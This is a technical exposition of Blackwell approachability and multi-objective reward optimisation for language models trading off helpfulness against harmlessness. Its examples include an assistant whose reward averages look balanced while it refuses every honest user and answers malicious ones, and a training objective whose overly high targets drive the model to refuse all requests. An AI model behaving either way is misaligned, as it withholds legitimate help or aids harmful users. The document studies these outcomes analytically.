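| | Malicious user | Honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Refusal | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

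If the assistant answers candidly with probability x and a fraction y of users are honest, its expected reward vector is (1 + x − y, 1 − x + y). Both entries are at least 1 only when x = y. For any fixed x, one reward falls to 0.5 or lower either when all users are honest or when none are. An assistant that answers candidly exactly when the previous user was honest gets an average reward vector close to (1, 1).

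That strategy can be terrible for individual users. If honest and malicious users alternate, the assistant refuses every honest user and answers every malicious one candidly, yet its average still tends to (1, 1).

Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, explains why the minimax theorem fails. The distance to a convex set is a maximum over directions, so measuring it is like adding a third player who picks the worst direction and in effect cooperates with the opponent. On the diagonal, the opponent can push the payoff to either side, and a fixed x can't guard against both. If the target is a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a line (or of a plane, with more rewards), only one direction matters, so the order of moves no longer does.

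### Blackwell's two conditions

Half-spaces are the key to the theorem. Shimkin states it for any closed convex set W, which is approachable exactly when either of these equivalent conditions holds:

- For every half-space that contains W, the agent has one mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in the half-space, whatever the opponent does.
- For every mixed action y of the opponent, the agent has a mixed action x such that r(x, y) lies in W.

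The second condition is response-satisfiability. The first condition shows how the agent can succeed without seeing y. In the diagonal example, the target is the intersection of two half-spaces, x ≥ y and x ≤ y. The agent can enforce x ≥ y by playing 1 and x ≤ y by playing 0. No single move enforces both, but the agent can switch between them, playing 1 when its average is below the opponent's and 0 when it is above. Blackwell's general strategy works the same way. Whenever the average payoff lies outside W, the agent enforces a half-space that contains W but not the current average, and the average moves towards W at a rate that carries over to the projection algorithm.

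Abernethy and colleagues give a short proof that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose that for every y the agent has a reply x whose payoff r(x, y) is in W, and take any half-space {z : u·z ≥ b} that contains W. Each reply then makes the weighted sum u·r(x, y) at least b. This weighted sum is a single reward, so by the minimax theorem the agent has one fixed mixed action that secures at least b whatever y is, which enforces the half-space.

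Now suppose the opponent has a mixed action y₀ to which no reply gives a payoff in W. The payoffs r(x, y₀) for all possible x form a convex set that doesn't meet W, so a line separates the two. The half-space on W's side of this line contains none of those payoffs. The agent can't enforce this half-space, because the opponent may play y₀.

The same y₀ shows why the conditions are necessary. If the opponent plays it in every round, the agent's average payoff approaches the set of vectors r(x, y₀), which all lie at least some fixed distance from W. Perchet calls a set *excludable* if the opponent can keep the average payoff away from it in this way. Every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable, but sets in general can be neither, and according to Telgarsky, Blackwell already knew of such cases.

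The agent needs a reply that meets the target against every mixture of the opponent's actions, not just against each action alone. For example, in a guessing game with a single reward, the agent earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, and the target is at least 0.75. The agent can earn 1 against heads by playing heads and 1 against tails by playing tails, but if the opponent tosses the coin fairly, every reply earns 0.5 on average. The condition is hard to check because it has to hold for all mixtures. Perchet reports that the problem is NP-hard even when the target is a single point, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

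Recent work applies Blackwell's condition to the problem of reaching *gradient equilibrium*. A system that makes a sequence of decisions, each with a loss, reaches gradient equilibrium if the average of the losses' gradients at its decisions tends to zero. In *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) treat each negated gradient as a payoff vector and take the single point zero as the target. They prove that gradient equilibrium is attainable exactly when Blackwell's condition holds, whereas earlier work had only a sufficient condition. They also show how to convert any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for the other, with the same rate of convergence up to a constant factor.

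### When moves have later consequences

In Blackwell's game, a move affects only the payoff of its own round. In a *Markov game*, the players' moves also affect the situation they face next, so a move that improves the average now can leave the agent in a bad position for later rounds.

Mannor and Shimkin, in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this setting with climate control. If only the average temperature matters, the controller can cool when the average is too high and heat when it is too low. In a greenhouse, the acceptable humidity depends on the temperature, so the target is a two-dimensional region. The average may then need to move in any direction, and each direction may require a different policy.

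Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, assume that play keeps returning to some reference state, and that the expected time between visits is bounded whatever the players do. Each period between visits then counts as one round. At each visit, the agent finds the direction from its average reward to the target set and follows a policy suited to that direction until the next visit. Because the agent switches policies only at these visits, each policy has time for its delayed effects to appear.

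Both of Blackwell's conditions carry over, in a theorem that Mannor and Shimkin credit to Shimkin and Shwartz (1993). Let v(u) be the highest long-run average of the weighted reward u·r that the agent can guarantee against any opponent. A closed convex set W is approachable exactly when, for every direction u,

v(u) ≥ the minimum of u·z over z in W.

This is the half-space condition written as an inequality. In the response condition, the opponent uses a *stationary policy*, whose choice depends only on the current situation, instead of a mixed action. Against each such policy, some mixture of the agent's stationary policies must have an average reward in W.

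For an agent that may not know the rules of the game in advance, Mannor and Shimkin choose a finite number of directions and run a separate learning algorithm for each. This brings the average reward within any chosen tolerance of an approachable target, although their bound on the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In a simulated greenhouse, they needed only nine directions. Over 100,000 steps, the average reached the target and mostly stayed along its edge while an opponent tried to push it away, which no stationary policy could have guaranteed.

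Yu, Tian and their co-authors divide play into episodes of fixed length that all begin in the same situation. Each episode then serves as a round, so they don't need the assumption about returning to a reference situation. Their agent estimates the rules by counting which situations follow which moves, and it gives rarely tried moves a bonus so that it explores them. Yu and colleagues observe that proving the two conditions equivalent needs no new idea here, since the proof relies only on the geometry of the target set.

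### Without an opponent

When a dataset supplies the prompts, nobody chooses them in response to the model, which is equivalent to having an opponent with only one possible action. The response condition then requires just one reward vector in W, so a target is approachable exactly when the achievable set meets it. Satisfiable and response-satisfiable sets are also the same. Mannor and Shimkin point out that a single stationary policy, possibly randomised, is enough here, so the agent doesn't have to track its average reward and adjust. In the running example, a system that answers usefully two times in three reaches (1, 1) without any memory of earlier prompts.

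This simplification depends on the prompts staying the same. If users change what they ask once they learn how the model behaves, they become an opponent again, and a fixed policy may miss a target that an adaptive one could approach.

The half-space condition still applies when drift is penalised, because the achievable set becomes convex again once we add every vector that is no better than an achievable one. Adding these vectors does not change whether the set intersects W.

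### Proving that a target is out of reach

The half-space condition gives a practical test. Choose non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m and compare two numbers:

- the best weighted reward, which is the maximum of w·S(π) over all policies π,
- the required weighted reward, which is the minimum of w·z over all z in W.

If, for some choice of weights, the highest weighted reward that any policy can achieve is smaller than the lowest weighted reward in W, then no policy reaches W. Suppose that the target in the running example is at least 2 on both rewards, and take the weights (2, 1). Every achievable vector s satisfies 2s₁ + s₂ ≤ 3, while every vector z in the target satisfies 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 6, so no policy reaches the target.

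A test that fails to rule out a target does not prove that the target is reachable, since other weights might rule it out. For example, with the weights (0, 1), the best weighted reward is 3 and the target requires only 2. But if a target is unreachable, some weights will always show it, because a line separates the enlarged achievable set from W. Negative weights are never needed, because the target sets in this family extend upwards without limit and a negative weight would make the required value minus infinity.

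The weights that prove a target unreachable become harder to find as the target gets closer to the achievable set. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1 and w is the weight on helpfulness, any w above 1/3 proves that a target of 2 on both rewards is unreachable. For a target of 1.2, w has to be between 0.6 and 0.8, and for a target of 1.01, between about 0.663 and 0.673.

For the power-mean targets M_p(z) ≥ c, the required value is

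c·(α₁·(w₁/α₁)^q + … + α_m·(w_m/α_m)^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1).

This is c times another power mean, that of the ratios w_i/α_i. As before, the special cases are defined by limits, with q = −∞ when p = 1, q = 0 when p = 0, and q = 1 when p = −∞. For α = (0.5, 0.5), c = 1.2 and weights w = (2, 1), the formula gives the following values.

| p | q | Required weighted reward | Does it exceed the best, which is 3? |
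|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −∞ | 2.40 | No |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 3.39 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.50 | Yes |
| −∞ | 1 | 3.60 | Yes |

So one calculation with the weights (2, 1) rules out a level of 1.2 for every exponent in the table except p = 1, where that level is reachable. These weights work so well because they match the slope of the triangle's frontier, which a designer would not normally know.

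### Why a stalled run is not a proof

Finding one policy whose average reward vector lies in W is enough to show that the target is reachable, apart from measurement error. Showing that it is unreachable requires an upper bound on the weighted reward of every possible policy. Training gives only a lower bound on the highest weighted reward achievable, because it measures only the best policy it found.

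Suppose the target is at least 0.9 on both rewards, which is reachable. A language model that almost always refuses may rarely or never produce a useful answer during training, and so never learn that such answers earn more. It then stalls at (0, 3), where the whole shortfall is in helpfulness. A designer might therefore apply the test with weights (1, 0), which compares the required 0.9 with the best possible helpfulness, 1.5. Using the observed helpfulness of 0 instead would make the target seem impossible.

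A run can also stall because the squared distance is not convex in a network's parameters, or it may be progressing too slowly to notice. In all of these cases, a policy that reaches W may still exist, even if training runs for longer without finding it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* handles this problem with explicit error bounds. Its algorithm repeatedly chooses weights and trains a policy on the weighted reward, scaled so that some policy can always achieve a value of at least zero if the target is reachable. If the trained policy's estimated value is negative by more than the training and measurement errors combined, the algorithm reports that the target is infeasible. This proves infeasibility only if the bound on the training error is correct, and such a bound is usually unavailable for a large neural network. The paper's implementation used networks with only 8,704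 parameters. Even then, when a run went on too long without the value reaching zero, the researchers called the target "empirically infeasible" and distinguished this from actual infeasibility.

The penalty for drift makes an upper bound easier to get. With weights that add up to 1 and β > 0, substituting the closed-form best policy for a weighted sum into the penalised objective gives the maximum directly:

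max over π of w·S(π) = β · the average over prompts x of log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(w·r(x, y)/β) over responses y drawn from the starting model. No trained policy appears on the right-hand side, so a designer can estimate the bound by sampling responses from the starting model and scoring them.

In the running example with β = 0.5 and a starting model that answers usefully half the time, take the weights (0.75, 0.25). The formula gives

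0.5·log(0.5·e^2.25 + 0.5·e^1.5) ≈ 0.972.

A target of 1 on both rewards requires a weighted reward of 1, which the penalty makes unreachable. The best policy for these weights earns about (0.99, 0.93), so a level of 0.93 on both rewards is reachable. The highest level reachable on both therefore lies between 0.93 and 0.972.

Estimating this bound from samples is less reliable when β is small. At β = 0.05, a response whose weighted reward is one point higher counts e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as much in Z(x). If the sample misses a few rare but excellent responses, the estimate of Z(x) can be far too low, and the test may then wrongly rule out a reachable target. So a designer who uses an estimated bound has to check how much it depends on the few highest-scoring responses, and whether it keeps rising as the sample grows.

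## The closest attainable outcome when the set cannot be reached

Even when a test rules a target out, the designer still has to train some policy. A natural choice is one whose reward vector lies as near to the target as any policy's can. The distance that remains is the *smallest attainable distance*:

D* = the minimum over all policies π of D(S(π)).

It is zero exactly when some policy reaches the target.

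In the running example, suppose the target is at least 2 on both rewards. The nearest outcome lies on the sloping edge of the triangle, where s₂ = 3 − 2s₁. The shortfalls there are 2 − s₁ and 2 − s₂ = 2s₁ − 1, so the squared distance is

(2 − s₁)² + (2s₁ − 1)² = 5s₁² − 8s₁ + 5.

The distance is smallest at s₁ = 0.8, which gives the outcome (0.8, 1.4) and D* = √1.8 ≈ 1.342. The system answers usefully 53% of the time and refuses otherwise. Its shortfall is 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, because each unit of helpfulness given up on this edge adds two units of harmlessness. The balanced outcome (1, 1) is slightly further away, at 1.414.

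Different exponents give different nearest outcomes. The table uses equal weights and c = 2. Its last column repeats the outcomes with the highest combined reward.

| p | D* | Nearest outcome | Outcome with the highest combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 0 | 1.19 | (0.35, 2.30) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| −1 | 1.26 | (0.58, 1.85) | (0.88, 1.24) |
| −∞ | 1.34 | (0.8, 1.4) | (1, 1) |

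For p = 1, the attainable outcome closest to the target set also maximises the combined reward. For the lower exponents, this is true only when c is the largest reachable level, not when c is higher.

Several policies can tie for the smallest distance. If the target is a weighted average of at least 1.2, with weights 2/3 on helpfulness and 1/3 on harmlessness, every outcome on the sloping edge has an average of exactly 1 and lies 0.27 from the target. Tied policies always have the same gap vector Π_W(s) − s, because if two had different gap vectors of equal length, an even mixture of them would come closer than either. So with p = −∞, all the nearest policies have the same shortfall on each reward and can differ only in their surplus.

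### Expanding the target until it is reachable

The same number comes out of Blackwell's theory by enlarging the target. The *δ-expansion* of W consists of every point within distance δ of W. Yu and colleagues call a target *δ-approachable* when its δ-expansion is approachable, so a larger δ means a harder target. Their agent minimises costs. With the signs reversed to suit rewards, their condition is

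v(u) + δ ≥ the minimum of u·z over z in W, for every direction u of length 1,

where v(u) is the highest average of the weighted reward u·r that the agent can guarantee.

This is the half-space condition applied to the expansion. Every point of the expansion has the form z + e, with z in W and e no longer than δ. Adding e lowers the weighted sum u·z by at most δ, and by exactly δ when e = −δu. The minimum over the expansion is therefore δ less than the minimum over W. Each direction u must have length 1, because a direction of length 10 would lower the minimum by 10δ.

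Without an opponent, a set is approachable exactly when some policy's reward vector lies in it. The δ-expansion of the target set, which includes every point within δ of it, contains S(π) exactly when D(S(π)) ≤ δ, so the smallest δ that makes the expansion approachable is D*. In the example, a target of 2 on both rewards is 1.342-approachable, and its 1.342-expansion just touches the triangle at (0.8, 1.4). The designer does not need to know δ in advance, because Yu and colleagues' algorithms bring the distance down to δ plus a term that vanishes over time.

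### Proving a lower bound on the distance

Training can show that D* is no larger than some value, because any policy's distance is an upper bound. A lower bound comes from the weights that prove a target unreachable, once the designer scales them to length 1. For an unreachable target,

D* = the maximum over u of [(the minimum of u·z over z in W) − (the maximum of u·S(π) over policies π)],

where u ranges over lists of non-negative weights with ‖u‖ = 1. These are the values for the running example with a target of 2 on both rewards.

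| Weights before scaling | Least value in W | Best achievable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.828 | 2.121 | 0.707 |
| (3, 2) | 2.774 | 1.664 | 1.109 |
| (2, 1) | 2.683 | 1.342 | 1.342 |
| (3, 1) | 2.530 | 1.423 | 1.107 |

When the difference is positive, no policy can get closer to the set than that difference. Equal weights give a lower bound of 0.707 on the distance, and the weights (2, 1) give the exact minimum distance.

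Half of the formula follows from a lemma that Xiong and Singh prove on the way to their convergence theorem (Lemma B.1 in their appendix). Let π* be a policy at distance D*. Some vector e of length D* leads from S(π*) to a point of W. For weights u of length 1, adding e raises the weighted reward by at most D*, so

the minimum of u·z over z in W ≤ u·(S(π*) + e) ≤ u·S(π*) + D*.

The best achievable weighted reward is at least u·S(π*), so no difference in the table can exceed D*. The lemma holds whether or not any policy reaches W, so the analysis does not require a reachable target.

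Some choice of weights also attains D*. Let s* = S(π*), let z* be its projection onto W, and let the weights be u, the unit vector pointing from s* to z*. No point of W has a smaller weighted value than z*, because moving a little from z* towards such a point would get closer to s*. Similarly, no policy has a larger weighted reward than π*, because mixing a little of such a policy into π* would bring the reward vector closer to W. So for these weights the difference is u·z* − u·s*, which equals D*. None of the weights is negative, because the direction towards the target never has a negative entry. The argument also holds with a penalty for drift.

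The best weights are therefore proportional to the gap that remains at the nearest outcome. In the example the shortfalls are 1.2 and 0.6, so the best weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. A designer can look for good weights by using the gap vector of the best policy found so far as the weights and computing the bound. If the bound is close to that policy's own distance, further training can't bring it much closer to the set.

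The lower bound on D* is nearly tight in the penalised version of the example. With β = 0.5 and a target of 1 on both rewards, the best weighted reward for the weights (0.75, 0.25) was 0.972, which is 0.028 below the weighted target of 1. Dividing this gap by the length of the weight vector, 0.791, shows that D* is at least 0.0356. A policy that answers usefully 66.2% of the time earns about (0.966, 0.987), which is 0.0360 from the target set. Further training could therefore reduce the distance by at most about 0.0005.

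### The effect of reward units

If some policy reaches the target, the units of the rewards do not affect which policies reach it, provided that the designer converts the target along with the scores. If no policy reaches it, the units determine how much of one shortfall is worth accepting to reduce another.

Suppose the designer of the running example measures helpfulness in units half as large. The responses and the demands on them stay the same, but every helpfulness score doubles, so the useful answer earns (3, 0) and the target becomes at least 4 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. The frontier is now the line s₁ + s₂ = 3, and its nearest point to (4, 2) is (2.5, 0.5). In the original units this is (1.25, 0.5), compared with (0.8, 1.4) before the change. The worst reward changes from helpfulness to harmlessness, and the share of reckless but useful answers rises from 53% to 83%.

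The Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of reward by how consistently annotators choose, which needn't match how much a difference matters. If annotators nearly always agree about which response is less harmful but often disagree about which is more helpful, harmlessness scores will be more spread out, and shortfalls in them will count for more in the squared distance. A designer with an ambitious target should therefore decide how many points of harmlessness are worth one point of helpfulness, and rescale the rewards to match.

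Scaling the target instead of expanding it by distance avoids this problem. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, point out that a target can grow through other nested families of sets, such as scaled copies of one set. Multiplying every point of W by a number t below 1 lowers the target level from c to tc. In the running example, the largest t that makes the target reachable is 1/2, which gives (1, 1). In the new units, half of the target is (2, 1), and the same policy reaches it. This relaxation amounts to maximising the combined reward. It does not depend on the units, but it still depends on where each reward's zero lies.

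### The least expansion against an opponent

With an opponent, the smallest δ has a formula of its own. By Blackwell's response condition, the agent needs a reply x to each mixed action y that brings the expected payoff into the expansion, so the *least uniform expansion* has the size

max over y of min over x of the distance from r(x, y) to W.

The assistant that can't tell honest users from malicious ones earns rewards (1 + x − y, 1 − x + y) when it answers candidly with probability x and a fraction y of users are honest. A target of at least 1.2 on both rewards is out of reach because they always sum to 2. The best reply is x = y, which earns (1, 1) at a distance of 0.28 from the target. This holds for every y, so the least uniform expansion is 0.28. If the assistant must use one fixed x for every y, the smallest distance it can guarantee is 0.7, by choosing x = 0.5.

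The agent can approach the smallest uniform expansion of W without knowing its size, because the nearest point of W and the nearest point of the expansion lie in the same direction from the current average. Mannor and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the NP-hardness of deciding whether a set is approachable. The agent only has to get close enough against the moves the opponent actually makes, and never has to work out the worst moves the opponent could have made. So a successful run does not prove that the set is approachable.

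### Competing with the best choice in hindsight

The least uniform expansion is chosen for the worst opponent, so it can be far larger than necessary when the actual opponent is easy to deal with. Mannor and colleagues look for a goal that adjusts to the payoffs that actually occur. In their setting, the agent may know nothing about the rules of the game, and in each round the opponent assigns a payoff vector to every action. After many rounds, one can average each action's payoffs and find the fixed mixed action that would have come closest to the target. The natural aim is to do as well as that mixed action. With a single reward to maximise, standard learning algorithms achieve this, since their long-run average reward is at least that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

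An agent cannot, in general, get as close to a target set as the best fixed mixture of actions in hindsight. In one example, the agent has two actions, A and B, with payoffs between −1 and 1, and wants its average payoff to be zero. For the first 1,000 rounds, A pays −1 and B pays 1. An even mixture would average zero, so the agent has to keep its own average near zero to match it. For the next 1,000 rounds both actions pay 1, so the agent earns 1 per round whatever it does, and its overall average rises to about 0.5. Always playing A would have averaged exactly zero over the 2,000 rounds.

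The agent could have prepared for this only by playing A throughout the first 1,000 rounds, which would have left its average at −1 if the opponent had then stopped or carried on as before. The opponent can repeat this pattern with longer and longer phases, so the agent repeatedly falls about 0.5 short. This happens because the best choice in hindsight can change faster than an average over many past rounds.

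Another of their examples shows that this also happens when lower costs are always better, not only when the target penalises payoffs that are too high as well as too low. Each action has two costs, and the agent wants the larger of its two average costs to be small. In the first phase, A costs (3, 4) and B costs (0, 5), so the agent has to play A. In a second phase of equal length, A costs (4, 3) and B costs (5, 0). Always playing B would have cost (2.5, 2.5) on average, but after playing A throughout the first phase, the agent can't bring its larger average cost below 3.5.

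A standard way to weaken an unattainable goal is to replace the hindsight distance with its *concave relaxation*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Its value is the largest average hindsight distance that can be obtained by splitting the observed averages into parts. Mannor and colleagues prove that an agent can always attain this goal, but it is too weak. In the zero-payoff example, suppose both actions average zero. This could happen if both actions gave a payoff of 1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half. The hindsight distance is 1 in each half, so the relaxation allows any average payoff from −1 to 1, even though an agent that plays each action half the time is certain to average zero.

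The paper's own proposal uses a *response function*, which gives a mixed action for any list of average payoffs. It also considers every way of splitting the observed averages, but it averages the payoffs that the responses would earn before measuring the distance. A payoff of 1 in one part can therefore cancel a payoff of −1 in another. If the response is the best choice in hindsight, the allowed distance when both actions average zero falls from 1 to 1/3. The worst split has three equal parts, where the two actions earn (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The best responses earn 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3.

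The following table compares the goals in this example. Each entry is the distance from zero that the goal allows.

| Average payoffs of A and B | Best in hindsight | Even mixture | Response-based | Concave relaxation | Least uniform expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
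| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the target is convex, the response-based goal built on the best choice in hindsight lies between the hindsight distance and its concave relaxation. An agent can attain the response-based goal for any response function. Mannor and colleagues' strategy divides play into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before each block, it compares the agent's total payoff with the payoff that the response function would have given on the earlier blocks. During the block, it uses a standard single-reward algorithm to reduce the gap. The error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times for Blackwell's strategy on an approachable set.

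The best choice in hindsight is not always the best response function. In the table, the even mixture is at least as good as the response-based goal in every row and better in two. The even mixture is also a response-based goal, with a response that never changes. Mannor and colleagues prove that at least one attainable goal cannot be improved on everywhere, but their proof does not show how to construct one, and they give no general rule for choosing the response function.

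In Markov games, where moves have later consequences, competing with the best response in hindsight is computationally hard even with a single reward, so Yu and colleagues considered that goal but settled for δ. For a language model with a fixed distribution of prompts, the opponent has only one possible action, so the hindsight distance, its relaxation, the response-based goal built on the best choice and the least uniform expansion all equal D*.

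### When the agent can only approximate its best response

All these results assume that the agent can find the best action for a given set of weights. No fast method is known for some problems, such as choosing the set of points with the lowest total weight that touches every link in a network. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber and Massalha (2025) ask what still holds if the agent has only an approximation algorithm, which returns an action whose weighted total is at most a times the minimum, for some known ratio a ≥ 1.

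An agent that relies on an approximation algorithm may miss the original target even when the target can be reached. In their example, scaled here to a = 2, the agent picks a number x between 1 and 2 and incurs the losses (x, 1), and the target is the single point (1, 1). Choosing x = 1 reaches it. But an algorithm that always returns x = 2 also satisfies the approximation ratio, and an agent that depends on it always incurs (2, 1). Doubling the target to (2, 2) doesn't help, because the agent still incurs (2, 1).

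However, (2, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2) on both losses, so Garber and Massalha enlarge the scaled target to include every loss vector that is no worse than one of its points. They prove that if the original target is approachable, the agent can approach this enlarged set with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If the agent can also find the opponent's best action only approximately, to within a fraction b of the maximum, the scaling factor becomes a/b. Their algorithm uses points that may lie outside the set of allowed actions and pairs each with an allowed action whose losses are no higher. The average loss of these points approaches the scaled target, and the agent's actual average loss is no higher, so it approaches the enlarged set.

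The theorem applies to non-negative losses, and changing the sign does not extend it to rewards, because a ratio guarantee depends on where zero lies. No one has a proven ratio for training a large language model either, but a designer who had one could use the lower bound on D* without finding the best policy. Suppose training guarantees at least 90% of the best weighted reward, and with the weights (2, 1), scaled to length 1, it returns a policy that earns 1.342. The best possible weighted reward is then at most 1.342/0.9 ≈ 1.491. A target of 2 on both rewards requires 2.683, so D* is at least 1.19. The true value of D* is 1.342, and the bound is lower because the designer does not know that the trained policy is already optimal.

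## How much minimum reward is guaranteed when the target is too high

The policy that gets closest to an unreachable target does not always do best on its lowest reward. When the target in the running example is at least 2 on both rewards, the closest policy earns (0.8, 1.4), although another policy earns 1 on both. A designer who sets such a target usually cares about the lowest reward, and needs to know how low it can be if the target is unreachable. Xiong and Singh give a guarantee for targets of the form "every reward at least c", which is the case p = −∞.

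They compare the result with the *max-min value* c*, the highest level to which any policy can raise the lowest reward. This is also the highest reachable c, and in the running example it is 1. Let π̂ be a policy at the smallest attainable distance from the target. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, with m objectives,

the lowest reward of π̂ ≥ c* − (√m + 1)·|c − c*|.

If the designer sets c to c*, the lowest reward is as high as it can be. Otherwise, it falls short of that maximum by at most (√m + 1) times the error in c.

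### Comparing the nearest policy with the max-min policy

The proof compares π̂ with a *max-min policy* π̄, whose lowest reward is c*.

1. Every reward of π̄ is at least c*, so each of its shortfalls is at most |c − c*|.
2. The distance is the square root of the sum of m squared shortfalls, so D(S(π̄)) ≤ √m·|c − c*|.
3. No policy is nearer to the target than π̂, so D(S(π̂)) ≤ √m·|c − c*| too.
4. A single shortfall can't exceed the distance, so every reward of π̂ is at least c − √m·|c − c*|.
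5. Since c ≥ c* − |c − c*|, every reward of π̂ is at least c* − (√m + 1)·|c − c*|.

None of these steps requires convexity, so the guarantee also covers a system that cannot randomise, or a network with a limited range of behaviours, provided c* is the highest minimum reward that system or network can achieve.

### Tighter bounds

The theorem does not distinguish between a target that is too low and one that is too high. Separating the two cases gives stronger bounds by a simple calculation, which Xiong and Singh do not include in the theorem.

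If c ≤ c*, the max-min policy reaches the target, so the smallest distance is zero. Then π̂ also reaches the target, and its lowest reward is at least c. In the running example with c = 0.5, this argument guarantees a lowest reward of at least 0.5, while the theorem guarantees only −0.21.

If c > c*, step 5 is unnecessary. Writing c as c* + (c − c*) in step 4 gives

the lowest reward of π̂ ≥ c* − (√m − 1)·(c − c*).

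Convexity halves the remaining loss. Let d = c − c*, and write the shortfalls of π̂ as d·u₁, …, d·u_m. With these shortfalls as weights, no policy has a higher weighted reward than π̂, as the argument for the lower bound on D* showed. In particular, π̄ does not:

u₁·S₁(π̄) + … + u_m·S_m(π̄) ≤ u₁·S₁(π̂) + … + u_m·S_m(π̂).

The left side is at least c*·Σu_i, because every reward of π̄ is at least c*. On the right, only objectives with a positive shortfall contribute, and on those the reward is c − d·u_i. The right side is therefore c·Σu_i − d·Σu_i². Rearranging and dividing by d gives

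Σu_i² ≤ Σu_i, or equivalently Σ(u_i − 1/2)² ≤ m/4.

No single squared term can exceed the whole sum, so no u_i exceeds (1 + √m)/2. The largest possible shortfall is d times this number, and hence

the lowest reward of π̂ ≥ c* − ((√m − 1)/2)·(c − c*).

This bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the achievable set. Suppose a system can use only two policies and their mixtures. Measured in units of d, the first policy has shortfalls (1, …, 1) and the second has shortfalls

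((1 + √m)/2, 1/2, …, 1/2).

The first is the max-min policy, because any move towards the second increases the largest shortfall, but the second is nearest to the target. Subtracting the second list from the first gives ((1 − √m)/2, 1/2, …, 1/2), and the dot product of this difference with the second list is (1 − m)/4 + (m − 1)/4 = 0. The segment between the policies therefore meets the line from the second policy to the target at a right angle, so every other mixture is further from the target.

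With 25 objectives, the second policy falls 3d short on one objective and d/2 short on the other 24. Its squared distance is 15d², compared with 25d² for the max-min policy. Squaring penalises the one large shortfall heavily, but the 24 small improvements outweigh it.

The table gives the largest loss in the lowest reward that each bound allows, per unit by which c exceeds c*.

| Objectives | Theorem 3.3 | Same proof, for c > c* | With convexity |
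|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A target that is too low by one unit can lower the minimum reward by a full unit, since training may stop as soon as every reward reaches c. With fewer than nine objectives, the worst-case loss from setting the target too high is therefore smaller than the loss from setting it too low by the same amount. The two losses are equal with nine objectives, and with more than nine, the loss from a high target is larger. A designer can avoid the loss from a low target by continuing to improve the policy after it reaches the target, but continuing to minimise the distance to a high target does not recover the loss.

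### What overshooting costs in the running example

For a target level c between 1 and 6, the nearest outcome minimises (c − s₁)² + (c − s₂)² along the edge s₂ = 3 − 2s₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives 5s₁ = 6 − c, so the nearest outcome is

(1.2 − 0.2c, 0.6 + 0.4c).

| Target level c | Nearest outcome | Share of useful answers | Lowest reward | Bound with convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 67% | 1 | 1 |
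| 2 | (0.8, 1.4) | 53% | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 3 | (0.6, 1.8) | 40% | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 4 | (0.4, 2.2) | 27% | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 5 | (0.2, 2.6) | 13% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 6 | (0, 3) | 0% | 0 | −0.04 |

Raising the target c by 1 lowers helpfulness by 0.2 and raises harmlessness by 0.4, until the system refuses every request at c = 6. Raising the target further doesn't change the outcome.

At c = 2, Theorem 3.3 guarantees a lowest reward of only −1.41, which is useless when no reward can be negative. Restricting the same proof to c > c* raises the guarantee to 0.59, and using convexity raises it to 0.79, just below the true value of 0.8. The true value is this close to the convexity bound because giving up one unit of helpfulness adds two units of harmlessness. If it added 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 units and the frontier still passed through (1, 1), the lowest reward at c = 2 would equal the convexity bound.

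The bounds also hold when the rewards include a penalty for drift. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that answers usefully half the time, c* is 0.972. The policy nearest to a target of 2 has a lowest reward of about 0.79, and the bound guarantees at least 0.76.

### Very distant targets turn into weighted sums

The move towards refusing everything follows from the algebra of the squared distance. If c is above all the achievable rewards, the squared distance is

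Σ(c − s_i)² = m·c² − 2c·Σs_i + Σs_i².

The first term is the same for every policy. As c grows, the second term outweighs the third, so the nearest policy comes to maximise the plain sum of the rewards. In the running example, that sum is largest at (0, 3). The third term matters only among policies with almost the same sum, where it favours more equal rewards.

A designer who chooses p = −∞ to protect the lowest reward, then sets a very demanding level for extra safety, can end up training on an unweighted sum of the rewards. Which objective the system neglects then depends on where the largest reward gains are, and the designer can't see this from the target's definition.

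Other exponents also lead to weighted sums. The power-mean target at level c is the target at level 1, written W₁, with every point multiplied by c. The distance from s to the larger set is therefore c times the distance from s/c to W₁. When c is large, s/c is close to the origin. Let z° be the point of W₁ nearest to the origin. Using the gradient of the distance there gives

D(s) ≈ c·‖z°‖ − (z°·s)/‖z°‖.

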